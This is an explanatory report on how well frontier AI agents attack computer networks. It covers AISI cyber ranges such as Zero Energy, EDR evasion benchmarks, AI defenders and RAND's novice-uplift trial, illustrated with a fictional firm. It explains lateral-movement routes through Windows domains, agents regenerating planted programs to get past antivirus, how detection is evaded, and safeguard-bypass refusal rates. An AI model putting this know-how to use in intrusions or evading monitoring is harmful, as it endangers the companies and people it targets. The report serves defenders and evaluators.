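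Software makers can also leave attackers fewer flaws and less time to exploit them. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical parts of programs in languages that prevent many memory errors. Industrial and medical equipment will be harder to protect, because its owners often can't install a fix until the next maintenance period or until the manufacturer provides one.

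## Network protocols and operating systems: the UK's Zero Energy test

A working exploit or a deceived clerk gives the group attacking Marlow Pumps control of one computer. The designs and contracts are on other machines, and to reach them the group has to understand how computers on a company network identify one another and control what each user may open.

### How Marlow's machines trust one another

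Marlow's employees log in once in the morning and then use shared folders and printers all day without typing their passwords again. A server called the domain controller makes this possible. It runs Active Directory and holds a secret for every user and computer. When the accounts clerk logs in, her computer proves to the domain controller that she knows her password. When she opens a shared folder, her computer requests a ticket, which is a short message containing her identity. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key that only it and the file server hold. If the file server can decrypt the ticket, it must have come from the domain controller, so the file server accepts the clerk without seeing her password.

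Computers have their own accounts and secrets and identify themselves in much the same way. Two machines at Marlow trust each other only because both trust the domain controller, and anyone who controls that server can pose as any employee. Many networks also keep older login protocols running for equipment that can't handle tickets. Each protocol has its own rules for proving identity, and an intruder has to know which protocols each machine accepts.

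A ticket establishes who the clerk is, but her permissions determine what she can open. Administrators usually grant permissions to groups of employees rather than to individuals, and they put groups inside larger groups. Folders also pass their permissions on to the folders inside them. This inheritance saves a lot of work, but it makes the consequences of a change hard to see. Suppose that in 2021 Marlow's IT department added the printer technicians' group to the group that manages the servers, so that a contractor could finish a job over a weekend, and then forgot about it. Five years later, anyone who takes over a printer technician's account can administer the file servers, although that account's own settings don't show this access.

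Ordinary work creates such links too. If an administrator logs in to the clerk's computer to repair something, Windows may keep proof of that login in memory for a while. An intruder who already controls the computer and knows how Windows stores this proof may be able to use it to act as the administrator. Until the proof is cleared, the clerk's computer is one step away from control of the whole network. Marlow's two IT employees would have to find and remove every such link, because an intruder needs only one chain of them to reach the file servers.

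### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, builds cyber ranges to test whether AI agents can work their way through such networks. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

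In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that was much better than its predecessors at building exploits, became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

Ten runs are too few to establish that the later version was better. Two equally good models could differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But small improvements at each step add up over a long attack. If an agent had to get 32 independent steps right without a second chance, it would succeed 30 percent of the time if it completed each step 96.3 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time if it completed each step 98.4 percent of the time. Cutting the errors per step by a little more than half would therefore double the success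 rate.

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower is AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and valves. Industrial equipment often uses protocols that ordinary office networks don't, so Cooling Tower tests rarer knowledge than The Last Ones does.

AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for the models to find. This made the ranges somewhat like puzzles, because the designer had ensured that a solution existed and had roughly set its difficulty. Nobody did this for Marlow's network, where the weaknesses are accidental, and a better-run company might have removed all the ones its administrators could think of.

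### A network without a planted route

AISI built Zero Energy to test models on a better-run network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as threat-modelled, meaning that its designers worked out how attackers might get in and planned the defences accordingly. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

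The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the range's main protections, most of which address Marlow's weaknesses. The network has three forests, which are separate installations of Active Directory with their own users and administrators. They divide office work, network management, and research and development, so an intruder who takes over the office forest doesn't automatically control the research forest. Administrators do their privileged work from a dedicated workstation, which keeps their credentials off ordinary computers. Machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder to alter a message or pose as another machine. The network also has endpoint protection.

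Each model started on a machine with security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no user name or password for any of the forests. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. As proof, it had to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account there, which is the scrambled form of the password that Windows stores instead of the password itself. AISI told the models the goal but nothing about how to reach it.

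AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of problems with the test's infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

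Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, but not of a perfect one. A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. Because every run used the same network, the results provide little evidence of how much the rate would vary between companies.

The price, $168, is low compared with what people are paid. It would buy about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the salary Google DeepMind used in its survey of attack costs, or roughly two days of work at the average pay on the Conti payroll. It covers only the use of the model, not the work of setting up the agent and the machine it runs on.

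The table makes the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra look larger than it probably was. A range with a single goal gives no credit for partial progress, so a moderate improvement can take a model from failing every attempt to succeeding every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on several other tests. On CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. On the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, the benchmark of real systems without planted flaws, it rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest tier, Elite. These gains are large, but the older model could already complete some of the tasks.

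### What the models had to know

According to Zorz, the models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography.

Protocol analysis means studying the messages that machines exchange to find out what each side requires and what it will accept. A protocol's published specification describes how it should work, but real products add options and exceptions, and some still support older versions. A specialist therefore has to know the specification and also check how a particular server responds.

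The internals of an operating system such as Windows include how it separates programs from one another, which rights a background service has, and where it keeps login secrets. Menus and standard tools hide these details, so someone can run a company's computers competently for years without learning much about them.

The cryptography involved is mostly about how keys are used rather than how to break codes. A person attacking or defending a login system has to know which key protects a message, which machines hold that key, and which parts of the message it protects. Strong encryption helps little if a poorly protected machine holds the key. Working this out often takes all three kinds of knowledge, which is one reason people who can do it are scarce. At Conti, the reverse engineers and the intruders belonged to separate teams.

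AISI was more struck by how the models used this knowledge. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built tools and repaired broken ones. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of the earlier ranges.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 challenges, Gemini 2.0 Flash often lacked the judgement to abandon a failed approach. The newer models evidently had enough of that judgement for Zero Energy. Their ability to repair tools also matters, because broken tools are a common obstacle for people who depend on ready-made ones.

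It is less clear how original the work was. AISI says it involved security research and devising new techniques. But Windows login systems are among the most studied in the world, so a model has had a lot of published research to learn from. A new technique can still be a fairly short step from known ones. The distinction makes little practical difference to a company that runs the same systems, since the route works either way.

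### What Zero Energy left out

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't apply to someone with an ordinary account. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but a run that lasts many hours gives the safeguards many opportunities to stop it. Of these two models, GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to misuse, but it also couldn't solve the range. Safeguards will offer less reassurance once open-weight models are as capable.

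The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the range's router was misconfigured and let them reach internal services and domain controllers directly. They still had no credentials, much like a visitor who plugs a laptop into a network socket in Marlow's reception. Because of the error, the test can't be counted as a complete attack from the internet. The error matters much less for what the models did inside the network, where most of the protocol and Windows knowledge was needed. Real companies also misconfigure routers, although defenders who follow good practice try to find such errors before an intruder does.

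The network had automated endpoint protection throughout, but no security team, human or AI, to review alerts and respond. This is a serious gap, because a model that experiments on login servers for 15 hours gives a team many chances to notice something odd. If the team then disconnects a machine or resets a password, the model may lose hours of progress, and the twelve successes are no evidence of how well it would recover. AISI therefore does not claim that the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage in a live network. AgentCyberRange examines more directly how agents fare against host defences.

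But many companies have no security team that would notice an intruder, and some that have one get little benefit from it. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which specialists from the US cybersecurity agency attacked two organisations that run essential services. The specialists gained control of the whole domain in both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

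The network also lacked virtualization-based security, which AISI turned off because it didn't work well on simulated machines. This Windows feature keeps certain secrets in a part of memory that the rest of the operating system can't read. One component, Credential Guard, protects login secrets, such as those left on a clerk's computer when an administrator logs in to it, so it might have closed some routes through the network. It wouldn't have closed all of them, and without a repeat of the test nobody can tell whether the models would have found another. The systems also lacked any fixes published since the beginning of September, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A company that installs updates promptly would have had most of those fixes.

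The Zero Energy network was small and had no cloud services. Most companies now rely on an outside provider for at least part of their login system, and AISI itself calls a network without one unusual. Cloud login systems use different protocols and have different weaknesses, so success on Zero Energy is only indirect evidence about them. The network also had no real users or old equipment, which left no staff who might open a malicious attachment, no forgotten accounts and no outdated permissions for an intruder to exploit. A large, untidy company would take longer to explore, but an intruder would probably find more ways through it.

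AISI also expects that its method understated what the models can do. Better software around the model, a larger budget or an experienced person guiding the agent could have improved the results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### The NCSC's response

In November, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had already warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months. He thought the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI had not invented new ways to attack. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

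Zero Energy raised a different concern because its builders had tried to keep out such weaknesses. Peter Haigh responded for the NCSC on the day AISI published the results, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which KBY Technologies summarises in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It also warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

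"A proportion" is vague, but even a small one would matter at these prices. If each attempt cost $168 and one network in twenty fell, an attacker would spend about $3,400 on the model for each success. Failed attempts would probably run longer and cost more, since a model that succeeds can stop, but the total would still be small compared with a typical ransom.

AISI's research suggests that open-weight models, which can be used without safeguards, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. The NCSC therefore expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. It advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

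Its technical advice closely follows the joint statement that the five countries' agencies made in June. It asks organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours of their release, and to replace or disconnect old systems that they can't scan, update or monitor. Most companies today take far longer to install fixes, and a company the size of Marlow, with two people in IT, could hardly do it within hours without automatic updates.

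The emphasis on internet-facing machines fits the evidence indirectly. Because of the router error, Zero Energy provides the least evidence about a network's outer layer. But it gives companies good reason to doubt that the inner layers will stop an attacker who gets past the outer one, so keeping attackers out has become more valuable.

### Which expertise the models supplied

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the knowledge of protocols and Windows needed to get from a network connection to full administrative control. It had no credentials, hints or human help, and the network had been built by skilled people. The group attacking Marlow would otherwise need an experienced intruder, of the kind Conti advertised for, to do this work. A person using the model as an agent would not need to understand tickets or inherited permissions, because the agent worked them out itself.

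The person would still have to give the model a suitable goal. AISI asked for one particular hash, so it was clear whether a run had succeeded. The group wants whatever would embarrass Marlow most, and a model can't check as easily whether it has found that.

Zero Energy tested Windows protocols, which are well documented and used on company networks almost everywhere. The evidence for industrial equipment is Cooling Tower, in which one model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. A model that knows Windows thoroughly may have to work out a device's protocol almost from scratch if only the manufacturer knows it. Attackers who want to sabotage a plant therefore have more reason to keep human specialists than attackers who want to copy files.

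Stealth is also part of this expertise, and an experienced intruder will often choose a slower route to avoid triggering an alert. The Zero Energy test had no security team trying to detect the models.

Many intrusions also succeed without much knowledge of protocols. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Against a company that leaves passwords exposed, a model with the skills of GPT-6.2 Astra has little advantage over a much weaker one. Its advantage is greatest against companies that have fixed the easy weaknesses and relied on the rest being too difficult for most criminals to exploit.

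## Endpoint detection: how AI agents fared against host defences in AgentCyberRange

The models that solved Zero Energy faced automated endpoint protection, but nobody was watching for them. In a company with a security team, an intruder also has to avoid alerting the team. Much of what the team sees comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

### From a recorded event to an alert

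An EDR product runs a small program, called a sensor, on each computer and server. The sensor records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which other machines they contact, as well as which accounts log in. It sends these records, known as telemetry, to a central system. If the accounts clerk at Marlow Pumps opens a malicious attachment, the sensor might record that her document viewer launched a second program, which contacted a server that no other computer at Marlow uses.

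The product uses rules and learned models to pick out suspicious events. A rule describes a pattern that specialists associate with attacks, such as a document viewer launching an administration tool. Analysts can easily see why a rule raised an alert, but the rule covers only what its writer thought of. A learned model uses examples of harmful and harmless programs, or a record of what is normal for a particular user or computer, to estimate how suspicious an event is. It can flag an attack that no rule describes, but it may also flag an employee's unusual but harmless activity.

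False alarms are a problem for both methods because harmful events are rare. Suppose Marlow's 400 computers each record 10,000 events a day, and the product wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. Marlow would get 40 false alerts a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, which a two-person IT department can't spare. Marlow could make the product less sensitive, but it would miss more attacks. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) therefore covers both problems. The testing lab runs a 14-stage attack to see what a product detects, and examines how the product distinguishes real signals from noise.

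An analyst who takes an alert seriously has to find out what else the intruder did. AVLab (2026), another testing organisation, warns that a single alert often doesn't show the full extent of a multi-stage attack. The analyst searches the telemetry for other affected machines and accounts, then disconnects computers, stops programs and resets passwords. If the analyst misses one stolen password, the intruder may be able to return.

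### Why quiet work is a separate skill

Someone can know Windows thoroughly and still set off an alert within minutes. Login protocols have published specifications, but makers of security products keep many details of their detection methods secret and change them often. Conti's testers had to retest the gang's malware after every update to Windows' antivirus program. The products are also becoming harder to predict. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that leading commercial EDR products have moved from rules that the customer sets towards AI components that make their own decisions.

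Intruders also get little feedback about detection, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. They can usually see when an exploit fails, but an alert appears on the defender's screen. An intruder may notice nothing until they lose access hours later, and then can't tell which of their last fifty actions gave them away.

One mistake can end the operation. If an attack takes 30 actions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alert that someone acts on, the intruder gets through unnoticed 21 percent of the time. Reducing the risk to 1 percent per action raises that to 74 percent. Being good at recovering from errors helps an agent less here, because every extra attempt is another chance to be noticed.

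Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. An intruder at Marlow would want to know when the administrators normally work, which programs they use and which alerts they have learned to ignore. Professionals learn to judge this by working on many networks, and criminals who can do so don't usually publish what they know, so language models probably have less material to learn from than they do for Windows protocols. When JordanConti advertised for network specialists who could deal with EDR, he wanted people who already had this experience.

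### Eight simulated companies

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI agents get in networks that may be defended. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built eight cyber ranges with 156 hosts in total. Of these, 43 were on the intended attack routes and the other 113 were decoys or ordinary supporting services, so an agent had to work out which machines were worth attacking.

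Four of the eight ranges required agents to deal with defences. Some had antivirus software that blocked common attack tools. In one, a monitoring program isolated suspicious files, watched running programs and outgoing connections, and could shut down malicious activity. In some ranges, an AI agent acted as a security operator and reacted to signs such as repeated failed logins. The defences also included honeypots, which are decoy systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so almost any connection to one is suspicious, which largely avoids false alarms.

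Each agent started with only the address of an entry point. It had 500 steps and two hours to take over as many hosts as possible. In a separate test, agents also received a map of the network and hints about specific flaws or leaked credentials. The table shows average success over three attempts.

| Model and agent software | Without hints | With detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 46.3% |
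| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM 5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons. GPT-5.5's percentages are consistent with 13 and 19 out of 41 targets. Its results also varied between attempts. Without hints, it solved 31.7 percent of the tasks in an average attempt and 43.9 percent at least once in three attempts.

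The map alone helped agents little. They improved more clearly when they also knew which flaws to look for, so they had trouble finding a route even when they could carry out its steps. In one failed task, the agents took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the credentials that would have let them continue. An experienced intruder would have used the wiki to learn about the rest of the company.

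Liu and colleagues also tested agents on 15 web applications containing 110 flaws. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1 percent of the flaws. It also discovered a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. As in the network tests, exploration was a major obstacle, and the agents did much better when they knew which pages contained flaws.

### What happened under defence

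When antivirus software removed a program an agent had planted, the agent could sometimes produce a version that the software didn't stop, and quickly regain access. So, at least against simple antivirus software, the agents could sometimes do the work that Conti's crypters and testers did for the gang.

But the agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs that could have exposed them to a real security team. This was probably partly because they chose targets poorly. They wasted many steps on hosts with no useful weakness, and the more hosts an intruder tries, the more likely it is to hit a honeypot. A model that gets better at choosing targets should therefore also be harder to detect, even if it learns nothing new about security software.

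The experiment doesn't show how much the defences reduced success. Liu and colleagues chart success for each range but don't compare the defended ranges with the undefended ones. The ranges also differed in layout and in the flaws they contained, so a fair comparison would run the same network with the defences on and off. In the task where agents neglected the wiki, they missed a route to a file-sharing program, which appears to be the one that the most active host defence guarded in one of the ranges. If so, those runs failed before the defence could have had much effect.

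The agents also had little reason to avoid detection. Their instructions encouraged them to work aggressively and compromise as many hosts as they could, and alerts didn't lower their score. A human tester with the same instructions would probably have set off many alerts too. The ranges also left out attacks on Windows domains, so the results provide little evidence about how well agents would stay unnoticed in a network like Marlow's.

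### Evasion scores that have barely moved

Irregular, the company that supplied the challenges for Google DeepMind's bottleneck study, tests the skill more directly. Its Atomic Challenges are short tasks in three areas, including evasion, which means avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares Sol with GPT-5.5, and Irregular later compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

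| Average success | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in two areas but only about half the time in evasion, where it did no better than GPT-5.5. The three areas have only 22 challenges in total, so differences of a few points mean nothing, but the gap between evasion and the other two areas is too wide to dismiss as a result of the small number of challenges.

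The models seem to have much of the relevant knowledge. In the first report, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 challenges at least once, including every evasion task. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22, and since it never failed in the other two areas, both unsolved tasks must have been in evasion. A model that succeeds on some attempts and fails on others lacks reliability more than knowledge. But when a failed attempt may alert the defender, reliability matters most.

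In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40 percent on operational security, its best area. Today's stronger models score a little over 50 percent on a different set of tasks. The results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that evasion has improved much less than exploitation since then.

OpenAI nevertheless gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says a model qualifies if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Neither condition mentions staying undetected. The card's six automated cyber tests all concern flaws, exploits or reverse engineering, and its evasion figure comes from Irregular. Anthropic's summary of Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities likewise highlights tests of finding and exploiting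 flaws.

### Why tests leave out the defender

Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI started building its own ranges partly because capture-the-flag exercises represent defensive monitoring poorly. Those ranges had security tools, but AISI didn't use them to stop the models. It had not set the endpoint software to block attacks, and it counted the alerts but didn't include them in the score, according to its description of the tests' limits, which dgavey quotes in a comment on the forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the ranges for that model also had no active defenders and no penalty for alerts.

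There are good practical reasons for leaving defenders out of tests. Human defenders are expensive, and they get tired and learn from one run to the next, so two models would not face the same opposition. Alerts are also hard to score, because one that gets an analyst's attention matters more than a hundred that nobody reads. Undefended tests were informative enough while models kept failing them, because a model that can't cross an unguarded network is unlikely to cross a guarded one. Now that models succeed, these tests can't show how much a defender would change the result.

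AISI has responded by building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Evaluators could also adapt contests designed for people. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a competition in which human attackers try to avoid detection. Recordings of their attacks help researchers test detection systems. If AI agents competed under the same rules, researchers could compare them with skilled people. Neither AgentCyberRange nor Irregular's scores allow that comparison.

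### A lasting limit or a neglected skill

The case for a lasting limit is that models haven't got better at evasion while their other hacking skills have improved quickly, and that evasion is hard for them for the same reasons it is hard for people. A model that reasons better still faces secret detection methods and missing feedback. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of NCSC advice and other sources, also reports that in early 2026 the NCSC thought AI attacks set off noticeable alerts and were relatively easy to detect.

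Developers may have neglected stealth because few tests reward it. They improve what they measure, and models practise on tasks with a clear result, such as recovering a string. Researchers can also measure stealth by placing a security product in a range and counting its alerts. This can give someone training a model the feedback that a criminal inside Marlow lacks.

The second explanation seems more convincing for the long run, but it doesn't rule out the first. Irregular did measure evasion, and the best model it tested still failed about half the time. For now, models are weak at avoiding detection, but there is little reason to expect that to be permanent.

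Many attackers also don't need to avoid detection for long. An extortion gang needs only enough time to copy the files, while a spy service may want to read a company's mail for a year, so one alert can ruin its work. GPT-5.5's runs in AgentCyberRange lasted 85 minutes on average. An agent that set off every alarm at Marlow at two o'clock on a Sunday morning could finish long before anyone saw the first alert.

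### When AI also defends

An AI defender could respond at that hour. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated networks, first undefended and then with a defending agent that could close weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond to them.

| Network | Without a defender | With the most effective defence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | All flags captured | None |
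| 30 hosts | All flags captured | None |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 hosts compromised | None |
| Company scenario | 11 of 13 hosts compromised | 45 percent fewer hosts, at a third of the speed |

These effects are large, but they don't all come from detection. The defenders also hardened the machines, which means closing off weaknesses in advance, so an attack could fail without being noticed. Some defenders finished their first round of hardening within minutes. In one arrangement, a single defender had full control of every machine. It had no employees to inconvenience, while a real administrator who shuts down a service during working hours may stop the company from taking orders. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security agents.

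In the company scenario, Alias Robotics' small model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and removed malware that the larger model had left in place. But it failed to remove the attacker. It didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the systems it was defending. The attacker compromised 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

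On the simpler networks, alias2-mini protected the flags as well as Opus 4.6 did, even though it captured only 1 of 27 flags as an attacker in another test. Defending a simple network from inside may therefore take less ability than attacking it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will remain useful because better models strengthen both sides. That is reasonable when researchers give both sides equally good models. Outside the laboratory, Marlow may still be running a defence that is a year older than the attacker's model.

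### AI for analysts

AI seems less reliable when it has to find an attack in recorded telemetry. In April 2026, the security company Simbian tested 11 leading models on this task, and none passed, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). Simbian sells AI products for security teams, so it benefits if models look inadequate without added software. Its result can be consistent with the defending agents' successes, because reconstructing an intrusion from millions of records is a different task from closing weaknesses on a known set of machines.

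Smaller, specialised systems may handle part of incident response. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned in a simulator, from 2 million recorded steps against varied attackers and networks, and then faced an automated attacker in a cyber range. They ran on an ordinary computer processor, so even a small company could afford the hardware. Five people with experience analysing logs did the same task, but that is too few to establish how such agents compare with professionals.

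The most immediate gain for defenders is help with sorting alerts. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, many of its partners already sell products that use Claude Opus to help with this sorting. If such a product correctly dismissed nine tenths of Marlow's 40 false alerts, checking the remaining four would take one hour, compared with ten hours for all 40. That only helps if the product rarely dismisses a real attack. SecurityBrief reports that many organisations already struggle with alert fatigue and hiring security staff. Small companies can also pay an outside service whose analysts watch their endpoint alerts.

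It is less clear how much these systems should decide alone. *The Defender's Window*, by the consultancy LRQA, advises companies to use AI to connect and interpret data for people, and to leave the decisions to them. That protects against confident mistakes, but waiting for a person gives a fast attacker more time. The answer may depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Marlow could let software disconnect the clerk's computer without asking anyone, since a false alarm would interrupt her work for an hour. Disconnecting the domain controller by mistake would stop the whole company from logging in.

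## Novices with AI help: the RAND trial and its 2026 retest

AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone. To measure how much a model helps a person who has never broken into a computer, AISI commissioned an experiment from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Novices with 2025 chatbots did little better than novices without them. A few months later, RAND gave the experiment's challenges to AI agents, which solved them all.

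### A randomised trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND wanted to study attackers below expert level, so the 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with cybersecurity backgrounds. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that led to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

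Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI. The models worked only as chatbots, not as agents.

RAND decided at random who got AI. If participants had chosen, the AI group might have contained more people who were already good with computers, and their success would have looked like uplift. Random assignment spreads traits such as ability, experience and persistence about evenly between the groups, even traits nobody measured. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the AI.

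Hacking contests don't assign AI help at random. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour contest in which 73 percent of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. But teams chose which way to register, and a team that can connect an AI agent to a contest platform is probably more skilled or more committed than average.

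Comparing one year's contest with the next has a similar weakness. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes a competition in which novices began taking part in categories where few had previously succeeded, and challenges that used to take a long time were solved faster. The organisers think AI is the most plausible main cause. They may well be right, but they can only infer this from the timing and pattern of the changes.

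### Little uplift on complete attacks

RAND's estimates of uplift on complete attack chains were generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI.

Results varied more on the easiest chain, where access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This is consistent with AI mainly supplying what people lack, and Aguirre and colleagues note that studies of other kinds of work have found similar "skill-levelling" effects. They still describe the evidence for a larger uplift among novices as limited.

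Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither speed-up was statistically significant. The comparison is also not fully random, because it includes only people who finished. If some weaker novices finished only because they had AI, they probably took longer than the strong novices who could finish alone, so the true speed-up for any one novice could be larger than 2.2 times.

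### Onboarding uplift

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation that got them started. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the chain.

Completion rates alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a chain has five questions. Without AI, 40 percent of novices get past the first, and 80 percent of those who reach each later question answer it. About 16 percent finish the chain:

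0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.164

If AI only helps people start, raising the success rate on the first question to 80 percent, 33 percent finish. The same share finish if AI doesn't help with the first question but raises the success rate on each of the others from 80 to 95 percent. RAND could tell these two cases apart because it had results for individual questions.

Onboarding uplift brings in people who would otherwise have given up in the first hour, so it increases the number of attackers more than the ability of each one. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. The group attacking Marlow Pumps has already decided to commit the crime and expects to profit from it, so if the uplift in the trial was mostly motivation, the group might gain less than the participants did. If the uplift was mostly basic skills, such as learning what to type first and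 how to read the reply, the group would gain as much as other beginners.

### What an insignificant result can show

A result is statistically insignificant when chance alone could easily have produced a difference of that size. Such a result doesn't show that the true difference is zero.

The trial may have been too small to measure the uplift precisely. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, 40 with AI and 40 without, and that 15 of the first group and 8 of the second completed the easiest chain. The uplift would be 17.5 percentage points, close to the figure RAND reports. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about -2 to 37 points, which includes both no benefit from AI and a near tripling of the success rate.

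A trial with groups of that size would detect a real 18-point uplift less than half the time. RAND would have needed about 190 novices to detect it 80 percent of the time, which is more people than the whole study had. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates. With about 40 people in each of the four groups, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

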